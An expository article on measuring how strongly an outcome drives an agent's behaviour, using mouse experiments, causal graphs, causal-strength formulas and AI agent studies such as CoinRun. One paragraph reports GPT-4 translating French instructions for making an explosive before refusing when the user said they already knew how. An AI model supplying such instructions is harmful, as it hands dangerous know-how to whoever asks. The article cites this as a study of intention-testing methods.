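# How strongly an outcome drives an agent's behaviour: graded measures

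## What it means for an outcome to drive behaviour

People explain much of what animals, people and machines do by its results. For example, a mouse turns left to get cheese, and a firm sets a price to make a profit. An outcome, in this sense, is a state of the world that the agent's action can make more or less likely. People often also describe how strongly the outcome drives the agent, as when they say that the mouse will do almost anything for cheese or that the firm cares more about profit than about market share. Graded measures put a number on that strength. They come from animal psychology, economics, the philosophy of causation and research on artificial agents, and because these fields began with different questions, their numbers do not all measure the same thing. The basic experiment is to change a fact about the outcome and observe whether, and how far, the agent's behaviour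 changes.

A cause comes before its effect, but the mouse gets the cheese after it turns, so getting the cheese seems unable to cause the turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* notes that David Hume made this order in time part of his definition of a cause. The philosopher Garson raises the same puzzle about organs, asking how filtering blood can explain why a kidney is there when the kidney must be part of the organism before it can filter blood. According to the encyclopedia's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr listed this apparent need for backwards causation as one reason talk of purposes remains controversial in biology.

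For behaviour there is a plain way out. The mouse has learnt on earlier trials where a left turn leads, and it arrives hungry. Both are facts about the mouse before it moves, and both can cause the turn in the ordinary direction of time. An experimenter cannot reach back from the later cheese to the earlier turn, but can change three things that come before the turn:

- **Which action brings the outcome about.** The experimenter can rebuild the corridor so that the left-hand door leads to the right-hand end.
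- **What the agent believes about that.** Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching matters for this, and adds it to the training routine. Only the runner's knowledge has changed.
- **What the outcome is worth, or whether it comes free.** The experimenter can feed the mouse cheese until it wants no more, as in outcome devaluation experiments, or hand over the cheese whichever way the mouse goes.

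Devaluing an outcome is easy to confuse with changing which actions lead to it. Moving the water in a maze changes which route leads to the water, but the water is worth as much to a thirsty rat as before. Strictly, then, this isn't devaluation, although Abel and Ho describe it that way.

### Two mice and a causal graph

In a simple example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor. An experimenter tosses a coin to decide which end gets a piece of cheese, puts it there in full view of the mouse, and the mouse goes left or right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. We can call this the even mouse, because it does equally well on both sides, and compare it with a lopsided mouse that does better on one side than the other.

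| | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Even mouse | goes left 80% of the time | goes right 80% of the time |
| Lopsided mouse | goes left 100% of the time | goes right 60% of the time |

Over many trials each mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, so a count of successes cannot tell them apart.

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that it directly affects. Here there are three variables: the side where the cheese lies (S), the mouse's move (D, for decision) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). The side affects the move, since the mouse sees the cheese, and the side and the move together settle whether the mouse gets it. The probability of any complete trial is then a product with one factor for each variable:

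P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D)

The factor P(D | S) is the mouse's policy, the rule that links what it sees to what it does. The table above lists two such policies.

An intervention changes one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. In the formula, the experimenter removes that variable's own factor, sets the variable's value and keeps the remaining factors. Interventions are central to Judea Pearl's and James Woodward's accounts of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses. They matter here because two things that usually occur together may affect the mouse quite differently, and only an intervention can separate their effects. An experimenter can also replace a whole factor with a different one. Rebuilding the corridor replaces P(T | S, D), the link from action to outcome, and leaves the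 mouse free to keep or change its policy.

### Goals and incidental drivers

A goal is an outcome the agent acts to bring about, so the agent changes its behaviour when different actions would achieve that outcome. An incidental driver, commonly a cue or a habit, also changes behaviour, but the agent does not aim at it. For example, a mouse might have cheese as its goal and also have a habit of turning left.

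An experiment can separate a goal from a cue. Suppose the corridor has a lamp at each end, and on most trials the experimenter lights the one beside the cheese. A mouse that heads for the cheese then behaves almost identically to one that heads for the light, and watching more of the same trials would hardly help to tell them apart. So the experimenter changes only the lamp, leaving the cheese on the left and lighting the lamp on the right. A mouse that goes left is following the cheese, and one that goes right is following the light.

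One such trial does not show whether cheese is the mouse's goal. A mouse with poor eyesight might follow the light because it has been a good sign of cheese, in which case cheese is still its goal and the experimenter has misled it. Repeating the trial shows the difference. If the light now regularly marks the wrong end, a mouse that wants cheese should learn to ignore the light or go the other way, while a mouse for which the light is only a cue keeps going to the light and missing the cheese.

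Researchers ran a similar experiment on an artificial agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for the agent to run. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved.

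The cheese raises the same doubt as the lamp. When the experimenter moves the cheese from left to right, both the location of the food and what the mouse sees change. The sight of cheese may simply trigger an approach, as the lamp might, regardless of where approaching leads. To rule this out, the experimenter has to set up a case in which approaching the cheese is the wrong way to get it.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested forty hungry chicks with a familiar food cup that moved whenever the chick moved. For twenty control chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick in the same direction, so a chick could reach it by walking towards it. For the other twenty, the experimental group, the cup moved twice as far as the chick. If one of these chicks walked a metre towards the food, the food retreated two metres, so the chick could reach it only by walking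 away. The control chicks performed well, but the experimental chicks did not. This is evidence against the view that the chicks walked in order to reach the food, but it isn't conclusive, because a chick may want the food and fail to reach it because it has the wrong beliefs about how the cup moves.

### The yes-or-no test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal definition of an agent on this kind of experiment. Under this definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

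Their example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right without seeing the cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.70 (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability 0.25, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left.

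Kenton and colleagues distinguish a lasting change to a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about over repeated trials, from a change to a single trial, which comes too late for the mouse to adapt. The test uses lasting changes. The experimenter varies one mechanism while holding every other mechanism fixed, and checks whether the policy differs between the two settings. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from that mechanism to the policy. For the mouse on ice, these arrows run from the slipperiness and the placing of the cheese to the choice. They run against the order of events within a trial because the mouse learnt about both on earlier trials.

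Whether a system passes the test depends on where one draws its boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before and so fails the test. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most programs that learn by trial and error, where the training process adapts but the policy, once frozen, generally does not.

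Further experiments of the same kind can identify instrumental goals, the outcomes that an agent pursues only because they lead to another outcome. The mouse on ice adapts to the slipperiness because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter instead delivers cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that reaching the right-hand square was only a means. The classification depends on which variables the model includes. If the cheese matters to the mouse only as food, and the model leaves out nourishment, the procedure will classify cheese as something the mouse values for its own sake.

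Ward and colleagues identify an agent's instrumental goals by considering what it would do if an outcome were guaranteed. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce that outcome too. A robot that fetches coffee needs beans. If it were given the beans, it could skip the step of getting them, so getting beans was one of its goals. Side effects don't meet this definition. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were certain to pay.

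An intervention can still mislead if it changes something besides the outcome being tested. Ward and colleagues tried a behavioural version of their test on GPT-4. When asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that getting help to the user had shaped its earlier answer. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. More likely than not, the extra sentence prompted the refusal by drawing attention to the explosive, although the test, read literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it.

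Even a clean experiment gives only a yes or a no. Kenton and colleagues' procedure draws an arrow whenever the two policies differ at all, so a shift of one percentage point counts the same as a complete reversal. MacDermott and colleagues criticise this binary verdict. If both mice turned round when the experimenter swapped the ends of the corridor, both would pass, and the result would not show the difference between them. A "no" can also mislead. If the mouse on ice reached its chosen side 60% of the time instead of 75%, right would still be the better choice, so a perfectly rational mouse would not change its behaviour, however much it wanted the cheese.

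The theory also doesn't match how ordinary animals behave. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct picture if agents always choose what serves them best. Neither the even mouse nor the lopsided mouse does this, because the best policy is to go to the cheese every time and both sometimes fail to.

### Three questions of degree

Asking "how strongly?" instead of "whether?" turns out to be asking several things at once.

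Response size is how far behaviour shifts under a particular intervention. The experimenter moves the cheese, or changes what it is worth, and records how much the probability of going left changes. The size depends on the intervention, so the same mouse may respond strongly when the cheese changes sides and not at all when the ice gets slightly worse.

Another approach is to measure how well a goal predicts the behaviour. The observer supposes that the mouse is after cheese, works out what such a mouse would do, and compares this with what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness is a score of this type. A goal can predict behaviour well without being the true goal. As long as the lamp nearly always marks the cheese, "it is after the light" predicts the mouse's movements almost as well as "it is after the cheese". MacDermott and colleagues accept that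 their score, which they compute from behaviour under a single set of conditions, can favour such a spurious goal, and they suggest that interventions might expose it.

A goal's weight is how much the agent gives up of its other goals to achieve it. The yes-or-no test does not measure this, as an example from Ward and colleagues shows. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these benefits would be enough on its own to make her give. The test classifies all three as intended, but it does not show whether she would give up more money for her friends' good opinion or to help strangers.

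Measures of how strongly an outcome drives behaviour can disagree, even for a mouse in a corridor. A mouse with nothing else to do may go to the cheese on every trial, so its direction depends entirely on which end the cheese is at, and the goal predicts every move. Yet the same mouse may give up the cheese as soon as the floor on that side is cold. Another mouse would cross the cold floor every time, but if the experimenter puts cheese at both ends, its choice of direction doesn't reveal this willingness.

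## The size of the change in behaviour

Response size is the simplest kind of strength to measure. An experimenter needs to know how often the mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left and how often it goes left when the cheese is on the right. These probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 for the even mouse, and 1 and 0.4 for the lopsided mouse. There are several reasonable ways to turn the two probabilities into one number, and they give different answers about which mouse responds more.

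Measuring how strongly a cause produces its effect raises the same problem. In *Probabilistic measures of causal strength*, Fitelson and Hitchcock (2011) surveyed the proposed measures for causes and effects that either happen or don't, and tried to work out what each one measures. In the corridor, the cause C is cheese on the left, its absence ¬C is cheese on the right, and the effect E is the mouse going left.

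### Four measures

Four of the proposals matter most for behaviour:

- **The difference**, from the philosopher Ellery Eells: P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C).
- **Probability raising**, from the philosopher Patrick Suppes: P(E | C) − P(E), where P(E) is the probability of going left over all trials, wherever the cheese is.
- **The ratio**, which comes from David Lewis's work on causation and which epidemiologists call relative risk: P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C).
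- **Causal power**, from the psychologist Patricia Cheng: [P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)] / [1 − P(E | ¬C)].

Since the experimenter tosses a coin to place the cheese, the even mouse goes left on 50% of all trials and the lopsided mouse on 70%. The results are:

| | Even mouse | Lopsided mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Probability raising | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
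| Ratio | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 |
| Causal power | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 |

The mice respond equally as measured by the difference. The even mouse responds more as measured by the ratio, since cheese on the left makes it four times as likely to go left. The lopsided mouse responds more as measured by causal power, which divides the difference by the largest possible increase. The lopsided mouse already went left 40% of the time, so its rate could rise by at most 60 points, and it rose by all 60. The even mouse's rate rose by 60 points out of a possible 80.

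Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, explain why such measures are similar but not equivalent. They build over a dozen measures from a few ingredients, chiefly sufficiency, P(E | C), and necessity, 1 − P(E | ¬C). The difference is sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, and causal power is the difference divided by necessity. Comolatti and Hoel stress how much the measures agree, but measures with shared ingredients can still rank cases differently. The even mouse has a sufficiency and necessity of 0.8, while the lopsided mouse has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.6. The difference is 0.6 for both, but causal power is 0.75 for the even mouse and 1 for the lopsided mouse.

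All four formulas need probabilities that come from an intervention. Otherwise, a drop in a barometer's mercury before every storm would score as a strong cause of storms, although low air pressure causes both. This example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*. In the corridor, the coin toss prevents this error.

The size also depends on the circumstances. According to *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures* (2012), Eells handled this by taking the difference in each background context separately and averaging the results, weighting each context by how often it occurs. Suppose the even mouse is hungry on four days out of five, with a difference of 0.6, and well fed on the fifth, with a difference of 0.1. The average is 0.5, which is a fair summary of the five days but doesn't match the difference on any one of them.

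### Counting right turns instead of left turns

Left turns in the corridor are no more important than right turns. To count right turns, the experimenter uses the same trials but takes cheese on the right as the cause and going right as the effect.

| | Even mouse | Lopsided mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Goes right when the cheese is on the right | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Goes right when the cheese is on the left | 0.2 | 0 |
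| Difference | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ratio | 4 | infinite |
| Causal power | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The difference is the same as before, but the other two rankings have reversed. The lopsided mouse now responds more than the even one by the ratio and less by causal power. This happens because causal power for right turns equals 1 − 1/ratio, where the ratio is the one for left turns. That gives 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6 for the lopsided mouse and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for the even one. Ranking mice by causal power for right turns therefore always gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio for left turns.

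Medical researchers face this choice whenever they decide to count deaths or recoveries. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, illustrate it with an invented trial in which drinking caffeinated instead of decaffeinated tea raises the chance of passing a memory test from 0.7 to 0.9 for men and from 0.2 to 0.3 for women. Caffeine multiplies the chance of passing by 1.50 for women and 1.29 for men, so women respond more when passes are counted. But men respond more when failures are counted, because men are 3 times as likely to fail on decaffeinated tea as on caffeinated tea, and women only 1.14 times as likely. Shannin and Brumback prove that if the four probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, such a reversal happens one time in six. Real experiments don't produce random probabilities, so this is only a rough guide to how often reversals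 happen in practice.

Neither the difference nor the odds ratio can reverse in this way. The odds of going left are the probability of going left divided by the probability of not going left, and the odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under the other. For the even mouse, the odds are 4 to 1 with cheese on the left and 1 to 4 with cheese on the right, so the odds ratio is 16. But the odds ratio is very sensitive to small changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. The lopsided mouse has an infinite odds ratio. If it went left 99% and 39% of the time, its odds ratio would be about 155, and at 95% and 35% it would be about 35, although the difference is 0.6 in all three cases. A few unusual trials could shift a mouse's odds ratio from one of these values to another.

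Shannin and Brumback advise researchers to check the ratio for both outcomes. They prove that when both ratios show the same group responding more, the difference and the odds ratio do too. They also advise reporting the underlying probabilities wherever possible. This is easy to do, but 35% of the 222 papers in a survey they cite did not report them anywhere. The advice is also good for studies of animal and machine behaviour, since a reader who has the 0.8 and the 0.2 can work out any of these measures. Measures from information theory compare whole distributions of behaviour, so researchers don't have to choose which action to measure.

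### Where the mouse starts from

Suppes's measure always equals the difference multiplied by 1 − P(C), so it depends on how often the experimenter puts the cheese on the left. With a fair coin, both mice score 0.3. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials and neither mouse changes its policy, both scores fall to 0.06. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, objects to this dependence using the example of a drug trial. The measured strength of a drug's effect should not depend on how many patients receive it, but Suppes's measure cannot exceed 1/3 with 100 patients on the drug and 50 in the control group, and it can reach 2/3 with the numbers swapped.

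The difference is harder to interpret when the agent learns. If the cheese is on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse may stop looking and simply go left, and then the difference falls as well. The fall is real here, because the mouse has stopped responding to where the cheese is, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the mouse wants the cheese any less.

The difference also depends on the starting point, though in another way. If an effect happens half the time without the cause, even a strong cause cannot raise its probability by more than 0.5. Fitelson and Hitchcock call this problem "floor effects", as Borner reports in a doctoral dissertation on causal explanation. An animal that already goes left on 95% of trials can increase that by at most five percentage points, so two animals that want the cheese equally may change their behaviour by very different amounts. Causal power can take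 any value between 0 and 1 whatever the starting point, unless the effect was already certain, in which case the formula divides by zero.

Cheng's formula follows from a simple picture of how causes combine. Suppose that C, when present, produces the effect with probability g, and that everything else together produces it with probability b. If the two work independently, the effect fails to happen only when both fail, so:

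P(E | C) = g + b − g × b

P(E | ¬C) = b

Subtracting one from the other gives g × (1 − b), and dividing by 1 − b gives g. Causal power is therefore the probability that the cause would produce the effect by itself. *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (2013) connects it with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's idea that a power belongs to a property and becomes apparent when no other cause is present.

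The picture doesn't fit the corridor well because it treats ¬C as a plain background, while in the corridor ¬C means cheese on the right, which draws the mouse the other way. An empty corridor is a better control. Suppose that without cheese the even mouse goes left 50% of the time and the lopsided mouse 70%. Cheese on the left then adds 30 percentage points for each, so its causal power is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the even mouse and 0.3/0.3 = 1 for the lopsided one. Cheese on the right adds 30 points to right turns, with a causal power of 0.6 for the even mouse and 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, for the lopsided one. The lopsided mouse gets a perfect score for left turns because it already turns left so often that the cheese has less room to increase them.

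In the model developed by the statistician Donald Rubin and others, the power lies in the individuals, who differ in how they respond to the same cause. This matters whenever an experimenter pools results from several animals, because a difference of 0.6 across ten mice could mean that every mouse shifts by 60 percentage points, or that six mice follow the cheese every time and four ignore it.

People seem to reason with something like causal power, at least about medicines. Borner describes an experiment in which Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) showed two groups of 25 participants the results of two drug trials, one of medicine A alone and one of A and B together, and asked whether B causes headaches.

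| | Medicine A alone | A and B together | Said B has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | headaches rise from 67% to 92% | headaches rise from 0% to 75% | 18 of 25 |
| Group 2 | headaches rise from 0% to 25% | headaches rise from 67% to 92% | 5 of 25 |

In group 1, the causal power is 0.75 in both trials and the difference triples, yet most participants concluded that B did nothing. In group 2, the difference stays at 0.25 and the causal power triples, and most concluded that B did something. The participants evidently expected causal power to be the same in both trials unless something changed it.

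Liljeholm and Cheng go further and argue that it would be self-contradictory to expect the difference to carry over. Borner objects that their argument assumes medicine A must produce the same number of headaches in both trials, which somebody who uses the difference need not assume. He adds that causal power has more freedom to stay constant across settings, but that only observation can show whether it does. An experimenter who hopes to apply a number measured in one corridor to another should measure both the difference and causal power and see which changes less.

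### Which conditions lead to which measure

To choose a measure, Sprenger starts with the modest assumption that causal strength depends only on how probable the effect is with the cause and how probable it is under some contrast. Strength must never fall as the first probability rises, and never rise as the second does. He then adds a condition that a measure might reasonably meet and proves which formula remains, treating formulas that always rank cases in the same order as equivalent.

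| Condition | What it requires | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Separability of effects | Widening the effect to include another event raises the strength only if the cause makes that event more likely | The difference |
| Multiplicativity | In a single chain of causes, the strength of the chain is the product of the strengths of its links | The difference |
| No dilution | Adding an unrelated event to the effect leaves the strength as it was | The ratio |
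| No dilution for prevention, plus a symmetry between causing an effect and preventing its absence | The same, but only for causes that make the effect less likely | Causal power for causes that raise the probability, the ratio for causes that lower it |
| Conjunctive closure | If a cause is equally strong for two independent effects, it has that strength for both together | log P(E \| C) / log P(E \| ¬C) |
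| Conditional equivalence | If two effects cannot come apart once the cause has happened, the cause is equally strong for both | P(E \| C) alone |

Most of the results in the table use the absence of the cause as the contrast. If the contrast is all trials, separability leads to Suppes's measure instead. Sprenger prefers the absence of the cause because of his objection about the size of the control group.

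Suppose a mouse goes left 70% of the time with cheese on the left and 10% with cheese on the right, and stays in the middle 20% of the time in either case. Moving the cheese doesn't affect how often the mouse stays in the middle, so separability requires the strength of the response to be the same for "goes left" as for "goes left or stays in the middle". The difference between the two probabilities is 0.6 for both, but their ratio falls from 7 to 3 and causal power rises from 0.67 to 0.86. Sprenger proves more generally that if adding the same amount to both probabilities never changes the strength, the strength can depend only on the difference between them.

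A mouse that finds cheese by smell illustrates multiplicativity. When the cheese is on the left, the chance of a smell from that side rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and that smell raises the chance of the mouse going left from 0.1 to 0.9. The differences for the two links, 0.7 and 0.8, multiply to 0.56, which is the difference for the whole chain. The ratios for the two links, 4.5 and 9, multiply to 40.5, but the ratio for the whole chain is only about 3.2.

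Adding an unrelated event to the outcome dilutes the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged, which favours the ratio if dilution is a fault. Suppose somebody in another room tosses a coin on every trial, and the experimenter counts the trials on which the even mouse goes left and the coin lands heads. The probabilities are now 0.4 and 0.1, so the difference has halved to 0.3 while the ratio is still 4. Sprenger thinks the ratio's insensitivity to the coin discredits it. He points out that, by the ratio, a painkiller has as large an effect on "less headache and lower cholesterol" as on headache alone, even if it does nothing for cholesterol, so a doctor might prescribe it for the wrong complaint.

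No useful measure can meet both separability and no dilution. Under separability, the strength depends only on the gap between the two probabilities. Under no dilution, the strength stays the same when both probabilities shrink in proportion, even though the gap shrinks too. A gap of 0.6 would therefore have to count the same as a gap of 0.3. Every increase would get the same score, so the measure would be no better than the yes-or-no test. Conditional equivalence conflicts with the difference more directly, because it requires that the strength not depend on what happens without the cause.

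Sprenger (2016) concluded in a draft, *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, that no single measure can satisfy all the natural constraints. The 2017 paper accepts that people mean several things by causal strength, but argues that when the question is what difference an intervention would make, the difference measure should be the default and using any other needs a special reason.

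Separability suits goals well, because an experimenter can divide behaviour in many ways, for example into walking left and running left, and it is convenient if the results for the parts add up to the result for the whole. Dilution suits them less well. If the experimenter counts "goes left with its tail up" and the tail is up half the time whatever the mouse does, the difference halves, although the mouse responds to the cheese as before. The difference is therefore a fair way to compare actions only if the experimenter describes them in equal detail.

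Causal strengths multiply when the causes follow each other in time, as with cheese, smell and movement. But it's unsafe to assume that strengths also multiply from an end back to its means, because the mouse on ice ignored a slight worsening of the ice and would have reversed its choice after a large one.

A harder case for the difference is causal overdetermination, in which a backup cause would have produced the effect anyway. In Sprenger's example, an assassin poisons the king's wine, and a second assassin stands ready to shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The king drinks and dies. The poison was sufficient for his death, so P(E | C) is close to 1, but the difference is close to 0 because he would otherwise have been shot. Sprenger replies that sufficiency and strength are separate ideas, which is a reasonable answer when deciding whether to intervene. The problem is more serious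 for goals. A person with two good reasons for a journey, each enough by itself, will still travel if either disappears. The difference is therefore 0 for both reasons, even though the person may care about both.

The conditions also don't involve aims, so a mouse that treats the lamp only as a cue can show as large a difference in behaviour as a mouse that wants the cheese.

### Splitting a response in two

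The difference also combines all the ways an outcome affects behaviour. Sprenger accepts this on purpose, because a doctor choosing a migraine drug mostly wants to know how often the migraine goes away. Someone studying goals often also wants to know how much of an agent's effort towards one outcome is for the sake of a later one.

A hypothetical agent moves around a grid of squares. One square holds a key, which opens a door that the agent has to get through. The agent fetches the key in 90% of runs. When the experimenter removes the door and leaves the way open, it fetches the key in 15% of runs. When there is no key, it crosses that square in 5% of runs, because the square is sometimes on its way.

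| | Key on the square | No key |
|---|---|---|
| Door that needs the key | 90% | 5% |
| No door | 15% | 5% |

The key adds 85 percentage points (90 − 5) with the door in place, but only 10 (15 − 5) without it. The other 75 points (90 − 15) depend on the door, so they are the instrumental part of the response, and the 10 points are the part that persists.

Causal researchers use a very similar measure called the controlled direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) sets out Judea Pearl's definitions. The total effect is how much the result changes when the experimenter changes the cause. The controlled direct effect is how much it changes when the experimenter also holds some intermediate variable fixed. The 10 points are a controlled direct effect, with the key's usefulness held at zero.

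The 75 points are less straightforward, because the effect of the key's use depends on the key being there. If the experimenter takes away the key and leaves the door open, as if someone had already used one, the agent has no more reason than before to cross the square. The key's use therefore adds nothing when there is no key, but removing that use when the key is there lowers the result by 75 points. The instrumental part is this 75-point drop, measured with the key present, and an experimenter who reports it should say so.

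The experimenter has to run all four conditions, including the one with neither key nor door (the bottom right-hand cell of the table), because removing the door may change the agent's usual route and with it the number of accidental crossings. If the agent crossed the square in 12% of runs with neither key nor door, only 3 of the 15 points would be a response to the key, and the instrumental part would be 82 points.

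The two parts can also have opposite signs. Schamberg and colleagues give the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of raising the risk of thrombosis directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. Similarly, an agent might dislike carrying the key. If it fetched the key in only 1% of runs without the door, compared with a 5% rate of accidental crossings, the persisting part would be −4 points and the instrumental part 89, still giving a total of 85.

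The parts add up in this way only when the response is measured as a difference. The ratio for the key is 90/5 = 18 with the door and 15/5 = 3 without it, so the door multiplies the response by 6, and 3 × 6 = 18. The persisting part is about 12% of the response in percentage points (10 out of 85), but about 38% on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. No fact about the agent makes one of these percentages the true one, so the percentage points are safer to report.

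Overlapping reasons distort the split, much as the second assassin did. Suppose another agent likes the key so much that it would fetch it in 90% of runs with or without a door. The instrumental part is then 0, even if this agent also wants to get through the door and would fetch an ugly key to do it. The split measures the behaviour that stops when the further outcome is no longer available, which can be less than the behaviour that outcome would be enough to produce.

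### What the persisting part may be

The 10-point difference that persists is not yet evidence that the agent wants the key for its own sake, and it may be due to chance. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true difference could be as low as 2 points.

If more runs give a similar figure, there are several possible explanations. The agent may value the key for its own sake. It may have another use for the key that the experimenter overlooked, such as opening a second door, in which case the key is still a means. Fetching it may be a habit left over from runs in which the door was there. Or the agent may mistakenly believe that it still needs the key, perhaps because it hasn't noticed that the door is gone.

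Further interventions can separate some of these explanations. If the experimenter moves the key to a new square, an agent that wants the key would go there, while an agent with a habit of visiting the old square would still go to the old one. An agent that wrongly believes it needs the key would also go to the new square, so this test can't rule out a misunderstanding. To test for one, the experimenter can make it obvious that the way is clear, or let the agent learn over many runs that it gets through without the key. If the rate then drops from 15% towards 5%, the agent was probably mistaken about needing the key.

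A habit may also fade with practice, so the experimenter needs both tests. Practice doesn't change an agent whose policy is frozen, as it is in most trained programs once they are in use. The experimenter has to give such an agent the missing information during the run. This includes the language models that researchers have tested with a key but no door. Even if the agent keeps going to the key 15% of the time, whichever square the key is on, this shows only that it goes after the key when it gives up little by doing so.

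## How finely an outcome steers behaviour

The key experiment counted how often an agent did one particular thing. An outcome can also affect which of many things the agent does. Suppose a maze has eight arms with cheese at the end of one of them, and a mouse that can see the cheese goes straight to it. Another mouse, in a cage, runs to a food hatch whenever there is cheese behind it and otherwise stays in its nest. In both cases the cheese can change the probability of an action from 0 to 1, which is the largest possible difference. But the cheese in the maze determines which of eight arms the mouse enters, while the cheese in the cage only determines whether the mouse runs to the hatch.

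### From influence to specificity

The philosophical idea behind this contrast comes from Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2000). An alteration of an event is either the event as it happened or a slightly different version of it. For example, a vase might have shattered a millisecond later and into more pieces (Goh 2020). Lewis says that one event influences another if a substantial range of small alterations to the first would have led to alterations of the second that are not all the same. He defines a cause as anything connected to its effect by a chain of such influences.

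Lewis was concerned with cases in which one cause produces an effect before another can, as with the poisoned king and the second assassin. A slower poison would have killed the king later, but giving the waiting assassin a different rifle would have changed nothing. Influence therefore identifies the poison as the cause, which the difference measure could not do. The same test can reveal one of two sufficient reasons for a journey, such as a concert and a friend in the same city. If the concert moves from Friday to Saturday and the visit moves with it, the concert evidently matters. The test doesn't reveal that the friend is also a reason for going, because the friend is free all week.

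Influence is controversial as a definition of causation. Jonathan Schaffer argued that it is neither necessary nor sufficient, and Noordhof, in *In defence of influence?*, replied that important parts of Schaffer's case are defective. That dispute matters less here, because Woodward (2009) uses influence to describe how causes differ and leaves the definition of a cause to his own theory. He connects the specificity of a cause with two ideas:

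- **Range of influence.** Many settings of the cause lead to many different settings of the effect. In an example from Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, a dimmer gives finer control over a light than a toggle switch does.
- **One cause, one effect.** Each setting of the cause goes with exactly one setting of the effect, and the other way round. A reliable toggle switch meets this condition perfectly, although its range of influence is small.

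A cause can produce a complicated result without having a wide range of influence over it. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, discusses proteins that trigger the growth of an entire body part. Biologists say that such a protein merely permits the process, since it only starts it. Similarly, a whiff of cheese might start a mouse on an elaborate ten-minute search of the maze, but if the search is the same wherever the cheese is, the smell has only started it.

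### Measuring range of influence in bits

Lewis limited his discussion to deterministic laws, so his definition doesn't cover a mouse that follows the cheese 80% of the time. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) uses information theory to define a numerical measure of range of influence that also works for probabilistic cases like this one.

Their measure starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable:

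H(E) = −Σ P(e) log₂ P(e)

The sum runs over all the values that E can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question is enough to find out how it landed. Eight equally likely arms have an entropy of 3 bits, because three questions that each halve the possibilities will identify the right one. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is how much the uncertainty about E falls, on average, when an experimenter sets C and an observer knows the setting:

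I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The hat on C shows that its value comes from an intervention. The result is the mutual information between the interventions and the effect.

For the even mouse, a coin decides where the cheese goes, and the mouse turns left on half of all trials, so H(E) is 1 bit. Once the observer knows where the cheese is, the 80:20 choice leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so the cheese provides 0.278 bits. The lopsided mouse turns left on 70% of all trials, so its entropy is 0.881 bits. Its move is certain when the cheese is on the left and has 0.971 bits of uncertainty when the cheese is on the right, an average of 0.485 bits. The cheese therefore provides 0.396 bits. Both mice shift by 60 percentage points, but the lopsided mouse scores higher because its move is certain half the time.

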